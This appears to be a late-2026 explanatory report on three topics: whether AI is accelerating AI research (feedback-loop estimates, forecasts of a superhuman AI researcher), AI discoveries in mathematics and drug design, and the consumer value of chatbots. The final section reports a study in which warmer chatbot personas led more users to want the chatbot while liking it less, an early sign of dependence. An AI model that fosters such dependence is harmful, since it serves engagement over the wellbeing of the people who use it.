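|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | nearly 5 years | about 18 years |

In practice r would not stay constant but should fall as software approaches whatever limit exists.

### Estimates of r

We can estimate r by dividing the number of times efficiency doubles in a year by the number of times cumulative research effort doubles, but neither number is well known. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is 3.3 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative effort triples every year, which is 1.6 doublings, r is about 2.1. But Epoch AI's range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so r could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6 even if the figure for effort were exactly right.

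Epoch AI's earlier work on image recognition estimated r at about 1.4, which is enough for acceleration, though language models may behave differently. But the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues put today's loops below the point where they would accelerate.

Estimates of r from past data are probably too high. While researchers were improving software, their companies were also buying more chips and running larger experiments, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not do. Some of the gain also came from better training data. Attributing all of the gain to research effort would overstate what extra effort alone would achieve.

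### Compute as a bottleneck

The most important thing the simple model leaves out is the compute that experiments need. A company that doubles its AI researchers but not its chips has twice as many ideas to test on the same machines. If doubling the labour therefore raises total research effort by only half a doubling, or about 41%, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. With r = 1.5 this is 1.12, so a loop that would have accelerated now slows down. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

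Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that algorithms improve only as companies invest in compute, so in their model time horizons grow in proportion to compute, and software alone can't produce an explosion. Because this conclusion follows from their assumption, it isn't evidence against a software loop. The steady growth of both compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025 supports the model, but METR's record suggests that time horizons began growing faster in 2024.

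Defenders of the loop reply that smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they have. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, makes this argument. It is plausible, since good researchers avoid many useless experiments. But the loop then depends on AI's judgement about which experiments to run, and AI is still much weaker at that than at writing code.

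### From METR's figure to 2027

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The calculation splits the doubling into two factors that multiply to 2, with AI contributing 2^0.8 (1.74) and everything else contributing 2^0.2 (1.15).

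The forecasters stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project's model suggest that researchers have to work five to eight times as fast to double the pace of progress. If so, they have to work roughly three and a half to five times as fast to reach a 1.7-fold pace.

Lifland and colleagues compare this pace with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning it far outdoes the best people at almost all mental work, by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team's median dates were later than the scenario's. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution at Anthropic is now five months ahead of the scenario, but progress on real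 research tasks at OpenAI is falling behind it, according to Naam's figures.

The new figure was a shock because the AI Futures Project had been moving its forecasts in the opposite direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because it forecast less help from AI before that point. The group's August 2026 update changed its forecasts little. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November.

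All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Previously, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. The forecasters now see a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, one better than top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

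Lifland and colleagues reached their dates for the researcher by several methods:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's help per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much work Claude does | Late 2027 |
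| Extending reports of how much AI speeds people up | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Apart from the AI Futures Model, these methods assume no further speed-up from automation, so most of the 2027 dates only require recent trends to continue for about another year.

### How far to trust the dates

The methods agree partly because most of them rely on Anthropic's records or METR's reading of those records. The mid-2028 date comes from extrapolating people's own reports of how much faster they work, and METR considered the polls of Anthropic's staff very weak evidence. The late-2027 date comes from extrapolating Claude's ratings of how much supervised work Claude leads. An AI could lead nearly all such work and still need people to decide what is worth doing.

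The February date has a different weakness. The forecasters ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Because this speedup was so unlikely under the model, the runs they kept tend to have unusual assumptions, which also determine what happens next. In the middle run of those kept, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's in September 2026.

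The tests of AI's judgement by Anthropic and by Kinniment and colleagues don't support this assumption. If AI's judgement is still poor, it must be helping mainly in other ways, such as by making code easier to produce, and the February date loses much of its support.

The forecasters also tried keeping only the runs in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May. The predicted dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in a typical run they kept. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the model's error highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion about its cause.

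The starting figure is also uncertain. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall ratio would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. With the ratio of 1.4 that METR found for all developers, AI's contribution would be 1.3. That would be much less surprising under the old model, so the case for moving the dates would be weaker.

Zvi agrees that the evidence points to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that the people who warn of these dangers form a small community, and that most of them still expect the most serious risks to be years away rather than months. Many of them changed their forecasts after reading the same redacted document, so their agreement adds little to METR's own judgement.

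### A jump instead of a loop

A one-time jump could explain much of the same record, as Ord argued about the large training run behind Claude Mythos Preview. A straight line fitted to scores from before and after such a jump would look too steep.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of AECI scores to test this idea. The pseudonymous writer found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. If the old slope was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24 rather than METR's 29. A jump with no change of slope does not fit, and Zvi likewise thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

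The recent slope may depend on fewer independent models than the graph shows. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, share dates with public models, and inferred that each pair came from the same pretraining run. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

A jump would delay the forecast by less than a year, because it has already brought AI closer to the target. The research taste method forecasts a superhuman researcher eight to ten months after the November update if recent progress continues. With dprkay's slope, it would take a month or two longer. If progress fell fully back to its old pace, it would take about 15 to 19 months, which means the first half of 2028. Progress after that point would differ more, because a jump gives no reason to expect each later advance to come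 sooner than the last.

### Davidson's three links

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, argues that two conclusions from METR's assessment need separate evidence. One is that AI will soon automate AI R&D, and the other is that progress will then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson finds strong new evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for continued acceleration. The acceleration depends on three links:

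- **From capability to research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger. ECI scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and Davidson had not expected that to supply so much additional research labour.
- **From research labour to total research effort.** Davidson thinks this link is only slightly stronger. Progress sped up although training compute did not grow any faster, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck view. But compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace.
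- **From research effort to capability.** This is the link that r measures, and Davidson thinks it is a bit stronger. METR believes that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025, so progress may have become easier to make.

Davidson argues that the less AI contributed to the faster progress, the stronger the third link must be, unless hiring, compute for experiments or some other input also grew unusually fast and could explain it.

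The strengths of the three links multiply. Suppose that a doubling of efficiency raises research labour by 1.5 doublings, because the AI researchers become better as well as more numerous, that each doubling of labour raises research effort by half a doubling, and that r is 1.5. The product is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is just above 1, so progress accelerates. If the second number is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the product falls to 0.9 and progress slows. No available data can distinguish 0.4 from 0.5, so it is easy to accept Davidson's view that the loop could still go either way.

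Some improvements may also work only in larger models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could never train models large enough to discover or use them. Davidson thinks METR's failure to find serious bottlenecks is only weak evidence against this. Davidson also revised the essay's broader claim about bottlenecks. The 12 November version said the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views, but the 18 November version says only that it counts against the most extreme one.

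In the earlier version, Davidson estimated that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop were too weak to accelerate it further. On a graph, the line would become much steeper and then stay straight.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, objects that people use "recursive self-improvement" for two very different processes. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball defines weak recursion as using a technology to make more and better versions of itself. Iron tools helped smiths make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and develop its successor on its own, which Ball believes has never happened.

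Ball finds ample evidence that weak recursion is growing quickly at AI companies, but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, and people probably still decide which tasks to specify. This agrees with METR's finding that people were still directing Anthropic's research.

The distinction between weak and strong loops is more useful for judging who controls AI development than for predicting its speed. Progress can accelerate for a long time in a weak loop if each generation of AI raises human researchers' productivity by a larger factor than the last, while a strong loop can slow down if new ideas become harder to find faster than AI improves. Ball accepts that a weak loop alone could bring faster progress over the coming year than any seen so far.

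Ball also reports an objection from critics of METR's assessment, who say that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR found that growth in training compute did not speed up, but this only partly answers the objection, because Anthropic also needs compute to run the AI agents that write code, generate training data and analyse experiments. Ball says every leading company has enormously expanded its compute for such agents since METR's baseline period. The objection also weakens Davidson's case for the second link, because progress that came with much more compute for agents is poor evidence that research can speed up without more chips.

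Even if the critics were right, AI's contribution would be real, but it would depend on money. A company that started at $5 billion and tripled its spending on agents every year would be spending $135 billion after three years and more than $1.2 trillion after five. Spending must eventually grow more slowly, and a loop that needs ever more chips would then slow too, unless better software could make up for the missing growth.

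### What to look for in 2027

The best test is whether the pace rises again in 2027 without faster growth in compute. If progress returns to the old pace, the AECI would rise about 15 points over the year. If the faster pace lasts, it would rise about 29. If progress feeds on itself, it should rise more than 29, with a larger gain in the second half of the year than in the first. Gains of, say, 18 points in the first half and 22 in the second would be hard to explain as the after-effect of one large model.

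The same pattern would have to appear in several models, because an error of a few points in one score could create or hide the difference between the two halves. Anthropic would also need to disclose how fast its computing for training, experiments and agents had grown. If that growth rate had also doubled, the critics' explanation would account for a rising index as well as the feedback loop does.

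AI's own contribution should also rise. If another assessment like METR's still put it near 1.7 in late 2027, after several new generations of models, AI's help would be steady but not growing. A figure of 2.5 or 3, with compute growing no faster than in 2026, would be strong evidence that AI progress had begun to speed itself up.

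## Discoveries in mathematics, engineering and medicine

If AI models are improving faster, people should also be making discoveries faster with them. By late 2026 this was clearly true in mathematics and in the search for security flaws in software. Most public records in engineering showed no change in pace, and US regulators had not yet approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

### METR's historical baselines

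News of an AI discovery means little without a count of how many discoveries people were already making. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) counts discoveries in mathematics, software security and engineering. AI agents gathered the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. METR looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in the total number of discoveries, made with or without AI. The total includes discoveries where people used AI without saying so, and it would hardly rise if AI only solved problems that people were about to solve anyway.

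For mathematics, METR used existing lists of unsolved problems. The most famous lists are too short to show a trend. By August 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Ben Green's list of 100 problems, in circulation since 2018, is a better test. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026 they solved three more, one of them only in part, and AI contributed to two of the three. At the old rate, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in eight months, so METR is right to call the evidence from these lists weak.

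The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left far more problems, but their solutions are hard to date. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Bloom warns against treating the site as a record of how quickly people solve the problems. The number of solutions rises in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain, and again in 2026, when AI solutions multiplied. The problems also vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that many had attracted little attention and proved easy once someone tried them.

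METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve computer methods. The table shows five of them.

| Record | What it measures | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | Speed of commercial planning software | Yearly gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% from 2022 to 2025 |
| CIFAR-10 contest | Time to train a small image classifier | An AI system cut the record by 23%, not unusual for this contest |
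| nanoGPT contest | Time to train a small language model | Five contributions credited to AI, a small share of the total |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | How fast the work grows for large grids of numbers | Down only 0.0024 in six improvements after 2010 |

The nanoGPT contest is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because training a language model with less computing is a central task of AI R&D. Contestants made little progress from January to August 2025 but have made regular progress since September, about when Anthropic's capability index began to rise faster. METR acknowledges that some contestants may have used AI without reporting it. AI companies also have good reason to keep such methods secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public model, Claude Fable 5, helps build frontier models. An acceleration inside the companies could therefore be missing from the public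 record, which offers little evidence of one.

### The results of autumn 2026

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger within three months. Erdős problems vary in difficulty, so Bloom picked 68 that were open in August and seemed especially hard and interesting. By 29 October mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. Public models were much weaker. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and it solved two of the 68 (3%).

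Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release. On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 long-standing problems, all from an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model solved about 9%. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that people chose the problems, but nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models.

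At release, 127 of the solutions came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the other papers. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mathematics is still too hard for it.

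The limit on the matrix multiplication exponent had the flattest trend of METR's engineering records. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* reports that it has now fallen from 2.3713 to 9/4, or 2.25. This drop is about fifty times as large as the previous six improvements combined. Multiplying matrices takes up most of the computing in AI, so a faster method could be very valuable. But Zvi (2026) relays in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

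The exponent describes only how the number of steps grows as matrices get larger without limit. If an ordinary method needs n³ steps for a matrix with n rows, and a new one needs a billion times n^2.25, the new method is faster only when n is above a trillion. A matrix of that size would have 10²⁴ entries, far more than any computer could store.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof after about six weeks' work with Claude. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's knowledge of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent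 specialists certified it within a day, but nobody fully understands it yet.

OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. People had solved one Millennium problem in 26 years before AI helped solve two in one autumn. At the old rate, the chance of solving two or more in three months would be about one in 20,000. Even METR's shortest list now shows an acceleration.

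But AI may have brought the Riemann proof forward by less than this suggests. Mathematicians are checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If the draft is correct, there would have been a proof without AI.

The practical effects of the proof will probably be slow to appear. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) explains that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and that many later results depended on it. The proof makes those results secure, but people could already use them if they were willing to assume the hypothesis.

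### Why mathematics moved first

Testing an idea in mathematics costs very little because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory, raw materials or volunteers. A company can therefore give a model 4,000 problems and lose only computing time on the nine in ten it fails to solve. Automatic checking also provides the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

An exact statement of what to prove also helps. In October an OpenAI model proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, a simplified description of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala explains that the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could verify the answer line by line. The strategy came from Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem,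 thinks ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). He considers the proof very important but doubts that it will change how physicists work. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the prize rules exclude this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory.

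Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because chess programs are also easy to test and Stockfish's progress hasn't sped up. METR suggests that models may suit some fields better than others, and that people spend far more on AI in some fields.

The steepest rise in METR's data was in security flaws, and spending may explain it. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 between January and 5 August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Finding security flaws is probably the fastest way for AI discoveries to reach the public, because a repair can arrive in the next software update. The size of the benefit is unclear because many flaws would never have harmed anyone. In the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose only 10%.

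### From a protein design to a drug

Doctors and patients already consult chatbots, but much of the hope for AI in medicine rests on new drugs, and a successful design is only the first step towards one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes an experiment at this early stage. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five proteins involved in disease and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of chemical building blocks and helped choose which designs to make.

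OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (11%) attached to their targets. The success rate varied widely between targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports 18 successes for IL-17A, an immune signal involved in psoriasis, and only one for the protein TrkA. OpenAI accepts that RFdiffusion, an older specialised model, had higher success rates in its original study, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing them. Biologists could already design such proteins, so the main advance is that a general-purpose model can now do part of the work.

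The 11% is close to the 9% of problems that OpenAI's model solved in October, but a protein that attaches to its target is a less finished result than a solved problem, because it may not change what the target does. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, notes that researchers must still find out whether the proteins also stick to other molecules, whether they hold together and what they do in the body.

The AI-designed drug closest to US approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis. The biotech company Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation and machine learning, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it in 2022. Takeda tested it in two randomised trials, with 693 and 1,108 adults. Participants received zasocitinib, an older pill called apremilast or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. After 16 weeks, these shares of patients had clear or almost clear skin:

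| Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693 patients | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| 1,108 patients | 69% | 30% | 13% |

In a separate trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients. That was over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib. The trial results are strong, but they are poor evidence about the models of 2026, because Nimbus designed the drug years earlier with quite different tools.

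AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) adds that the label "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning, since AI may help with one step or with all of them. The label is easier to justify for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, because AI chose both the biological target and the molecule. Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) reports that the work took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20 (DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç, tarihte ilk kez onay öncesi* (2025)). The result is promising, but only a larger trial can confirm it.

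Whether any AI drug had won approval by December 2026 depends on the definition. The FDA had approved none, but China had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 treatment that AI helped to find. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* explains that researchers used a chemical method to narrow 49 billion compounds to more than 100 candidates, which AI cut to nine within days. Getting from the first candidate to the end of clinical trials then took three and a half years, even with help from AI.

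### When a molecule found in 2026 could reach patients

The trial lengths and pass rates in this table follow the FDA's typical figures, which are approximate. The times for early testing and the final review are rough assumptions.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 6 months | 1 year | |
| Phase 1, safety in 20–100 people | 6 months | 6 months | 70% |
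| Phase 2, first signs of benefit | 6 months | 2 years | 33% |
| Phase 3, up to 3,000 patients | 1 year | 4 years | 25–30% |
| FDA review | 6 months | 1 year | |
| Total | 3 years | 8.5 years | |

A molecule that researchers found in December 2026 would therefore reach patients between late 2029 and mid-2035, or later if companies paused between phases to analyse results and recruit volunteers. But of 100 molecules that entered Phase 1, about 70 would reach Phase 2, 23 would reach Phase 3, and only six or seven would pass it.

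AI could do more for patients by choosing molecules that are more likely to pass trials than by designing molecules faster. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) reports that companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs through Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. If that difference lasted, the same number of trials would produce about one and a half times as many drugs, though no sooner. But the data are limited. With only 20 drugs, a 45% success rate would mean nine successes, compared with about six at the industry rate, and chance alone would produce a result that good about one time in ten.

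Because of this delay, the medicines on sale today can't show whether the models of 2026 are good at finding drugs. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, that will be a success for older tools. The first useful evidence about current models will be how many of their molecules pass Phase 2 trials, probably from 2028 onwards. For now, claims that these models benefit the public have to rest on things that reach people almost at once, such as software repairs and chatbots.

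## What free and cheap chatbots are worth to their users

Chatbots reach the public much faster than new medicines do, and most of their US users pay nothing. Economists estimate that generative AI, which produces text or images on request, was worth $183 billion a year to Americans by July 2026. But that total depends heavily on a minority who say they would not give it up for a month even if paid hundreds of dollars. Trials of general-purpose chatbots have found little sign that they improve people's wellbeing.

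### Why GDP misses a free service

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the market value of what a country produces, so a free service adds nothing to it directly. Suppose a tenant pays a translator $40 to translate a letter one year. The next year a free chatbot translates a similar letter, and the tenant spends the $40 on a restaurant meal. GDP is the same in both years, but in the second year the tenant gets both a translation and a meal.

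GDP can even miss an improvement in a whole industry. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) point out that free online services have replaced many of the CDs and encyclopedias people used to buy, so sales can fall while customers get more. Brookings, a US research institute, notes that companies often build AI into office software without raising its price.

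Consumer surplus measures these gains. For example, three people might use the same chatbot. One pays $20 a month for it but would pay up to $50, a surplus of $30. Another uses the free version and would pay up to $5, a surplus of $5. The third also uses the free version but wouldn't miss it. Together they have a surplus of $35 a month, while the company records sales of $20.

### How much money it takes to make people stop

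People tend to give low answers when asked what they would pay for something they already get free. Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis therefore ask how much money people would need to give it up. Each person in their surveys sees one randomly chosen sum and says whether they would accept it in return for a month without any AI tools. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives these results for US users:

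| Payment for a month without AI | Share who would refuse it (rounded) |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

The average value per user is the area under the curve through these points. Joining the points with straight lines and stopping at $400 gives about $98 a month, which is the published average. A subscriber who gives up AI also saves the subscription fee, so the answers are already net of the fee.

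For 82.3 million regular users, $98 a month each comes to about $97 billion over 12 months. *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, August 2025) gives this figure as the consumer surplus for 2024. US revenue from these tools was about $7 billion, so users received roughly 93% of the combined surplus and revenue. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts $97 billion at about 0.33% of US GDP.

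The figure for 2024 may be too high, because it is unclear when the survey took place. Collis dates it to the end of 2024, but Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, give the same $98 as the average for July 2025. They also mention a smaller survey from December 2024 in which the median user wanted only $0.52. Their newer estimates use larger numbers of users:

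| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The most recent total, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user has fallen slightly since March, so all of the increase in the total came from growth in the number of users, which must have passed 122 million. New users may value AI less than early adopters do. Still, the average user did not report getting more out of the best models, even though they improved a good deal in those four months.

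### A minority of users accounts for most of the value

About half of the $98 average comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, so that half depends on the roughly one in four users who would refuse $150 to give up every AI tool for a month. Another 44% of users would accept $1.

The average is the right figure for calculating a total, because the gains of enthusiastic users count too. The median better reflects what a typical user gets. In March 2026 it was less than a tenth of the average, though it has grown faster than the average, more than tripling in eight months. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high value, as we would expect if people answered sensibly.

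The total also depends on the assumption that no one's access is worth more than $500. In March 2026, 12% of users refused $500, the highest offer. If all of them would have needed $1,000 to give up access, the average would rise by $60 a month and the total by $83 billion a year. If some of them refused because they disliked the question, the total would be too high instead.

None of these users had to give up anything, because the offers were hypothetical. In their earlier study of Facebook, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers told people that one respondent in 200 would actually be paid to leave the site for a month, once their absence was verified. The median user in 2016 wanted about $48. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high with real payments as with hypothetical ones, which suggests that the AI figures could be too low. But leaving Facebook means losing touch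 with friends, so the same ratio may not apply to a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any bias probably affects every survey similarly, which makes the growth in estimated value more reliable than its level.

Adding the whole $172 billion to GDP would count some gains twice. Nearly half of the users in March 2026 used AI in their jobs, and one reason to refuse $100 is the fear of falling behind colleagues. If AI helps an employee produce more, GDP already includes the extra output, and some of the benefit goes to the employer.

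The answers also depend on what else is available. Suppose someone got $20 of value a month from a forum where strangers answered questions. Then the strangers leave for a chatbot, which is worth $30 a month to this person, and the forum closes. Without the chatbot, this person would now lose the full $30 a month, although AI has made them only $10 a month better off. A survey that starts after the forum closes can't detect the difference.

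Other errors make the estimate too low. People may forget about the AI inside search engines and customer service when they answer, and a year without AI could be more than twelve times as bad as a month without it.

### What people use chatbots for

Most everyday use is practical. A 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues sorted more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's leading categories as practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages.

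In a March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, about 83% of users used AI to find information, 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing. Since 51.4% did not use it for their jobs, much of its value must come from private life. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. People of college age write almost half of the messages it receives, and over 25% of what they write has to do with learning.

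A small share of messages can still come from many people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative survey of 2,028 British adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 4% did so daily.

### Cheaper AI and the monthly bill

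The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The estimate, made for Epoch AI, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

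The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Other methods give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

Households don't save at nearly this rate. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach each score, but people rarely switch to the cheapest model for every question, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes. Someone who subscribes at $20 a month for two years pays the same price throughout, even if the cost of a fixed level of performance drops 169-fold in that time. The subscriber gains only if the company uses the savings to offer a better model or higher usage limits.

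Falling prices help people who don't pay mainly because companies can afford to give more away. A hundred science questions a month would have cost $30 to answer at the January 2025 price and about 4 cents at the later one. Another hundredfold fall would save less than 4 cents a month, so further price cuts matter mostly for heavier uses, such as agents that work for hours. Some of the fall may not last. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggests that prices are low partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

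Free access usually means a weaker product. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes an experiment in which 306 Americans imagined choosing a ChatGPT plan. The free plan had an older model, fewer capabilities and restricted access at busy times, while $20 a month bought the latest model and full capabilities. About 16% of participants already paid for a subscription. In the March 2026 survey, the share with paid access was 25.5%, but that included people whose employers paid.

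### Loneliness, dependence and advice

A high asking price may be a sign of dependence. Someone who finds it painful to stop might refuse $500 to give up a chatbot whether or not it improves their life, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't account for "digital addiction". This matters because much of the total comes from people who would refuse large sums.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people can come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated how likeable and engaging it was, and each week they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended.

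For 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together, as we would expect if people valued the product for good reasons. But 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependence. Warmer versions produced about one more such case for every 23 people than colder versions did. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health after a month. The experiment didn't diagnose dependence, and most ChatGPT use is more practical than these conversations were. Even so, some of the value people place on chatbots may reflect a habit they no longer enjoy much.

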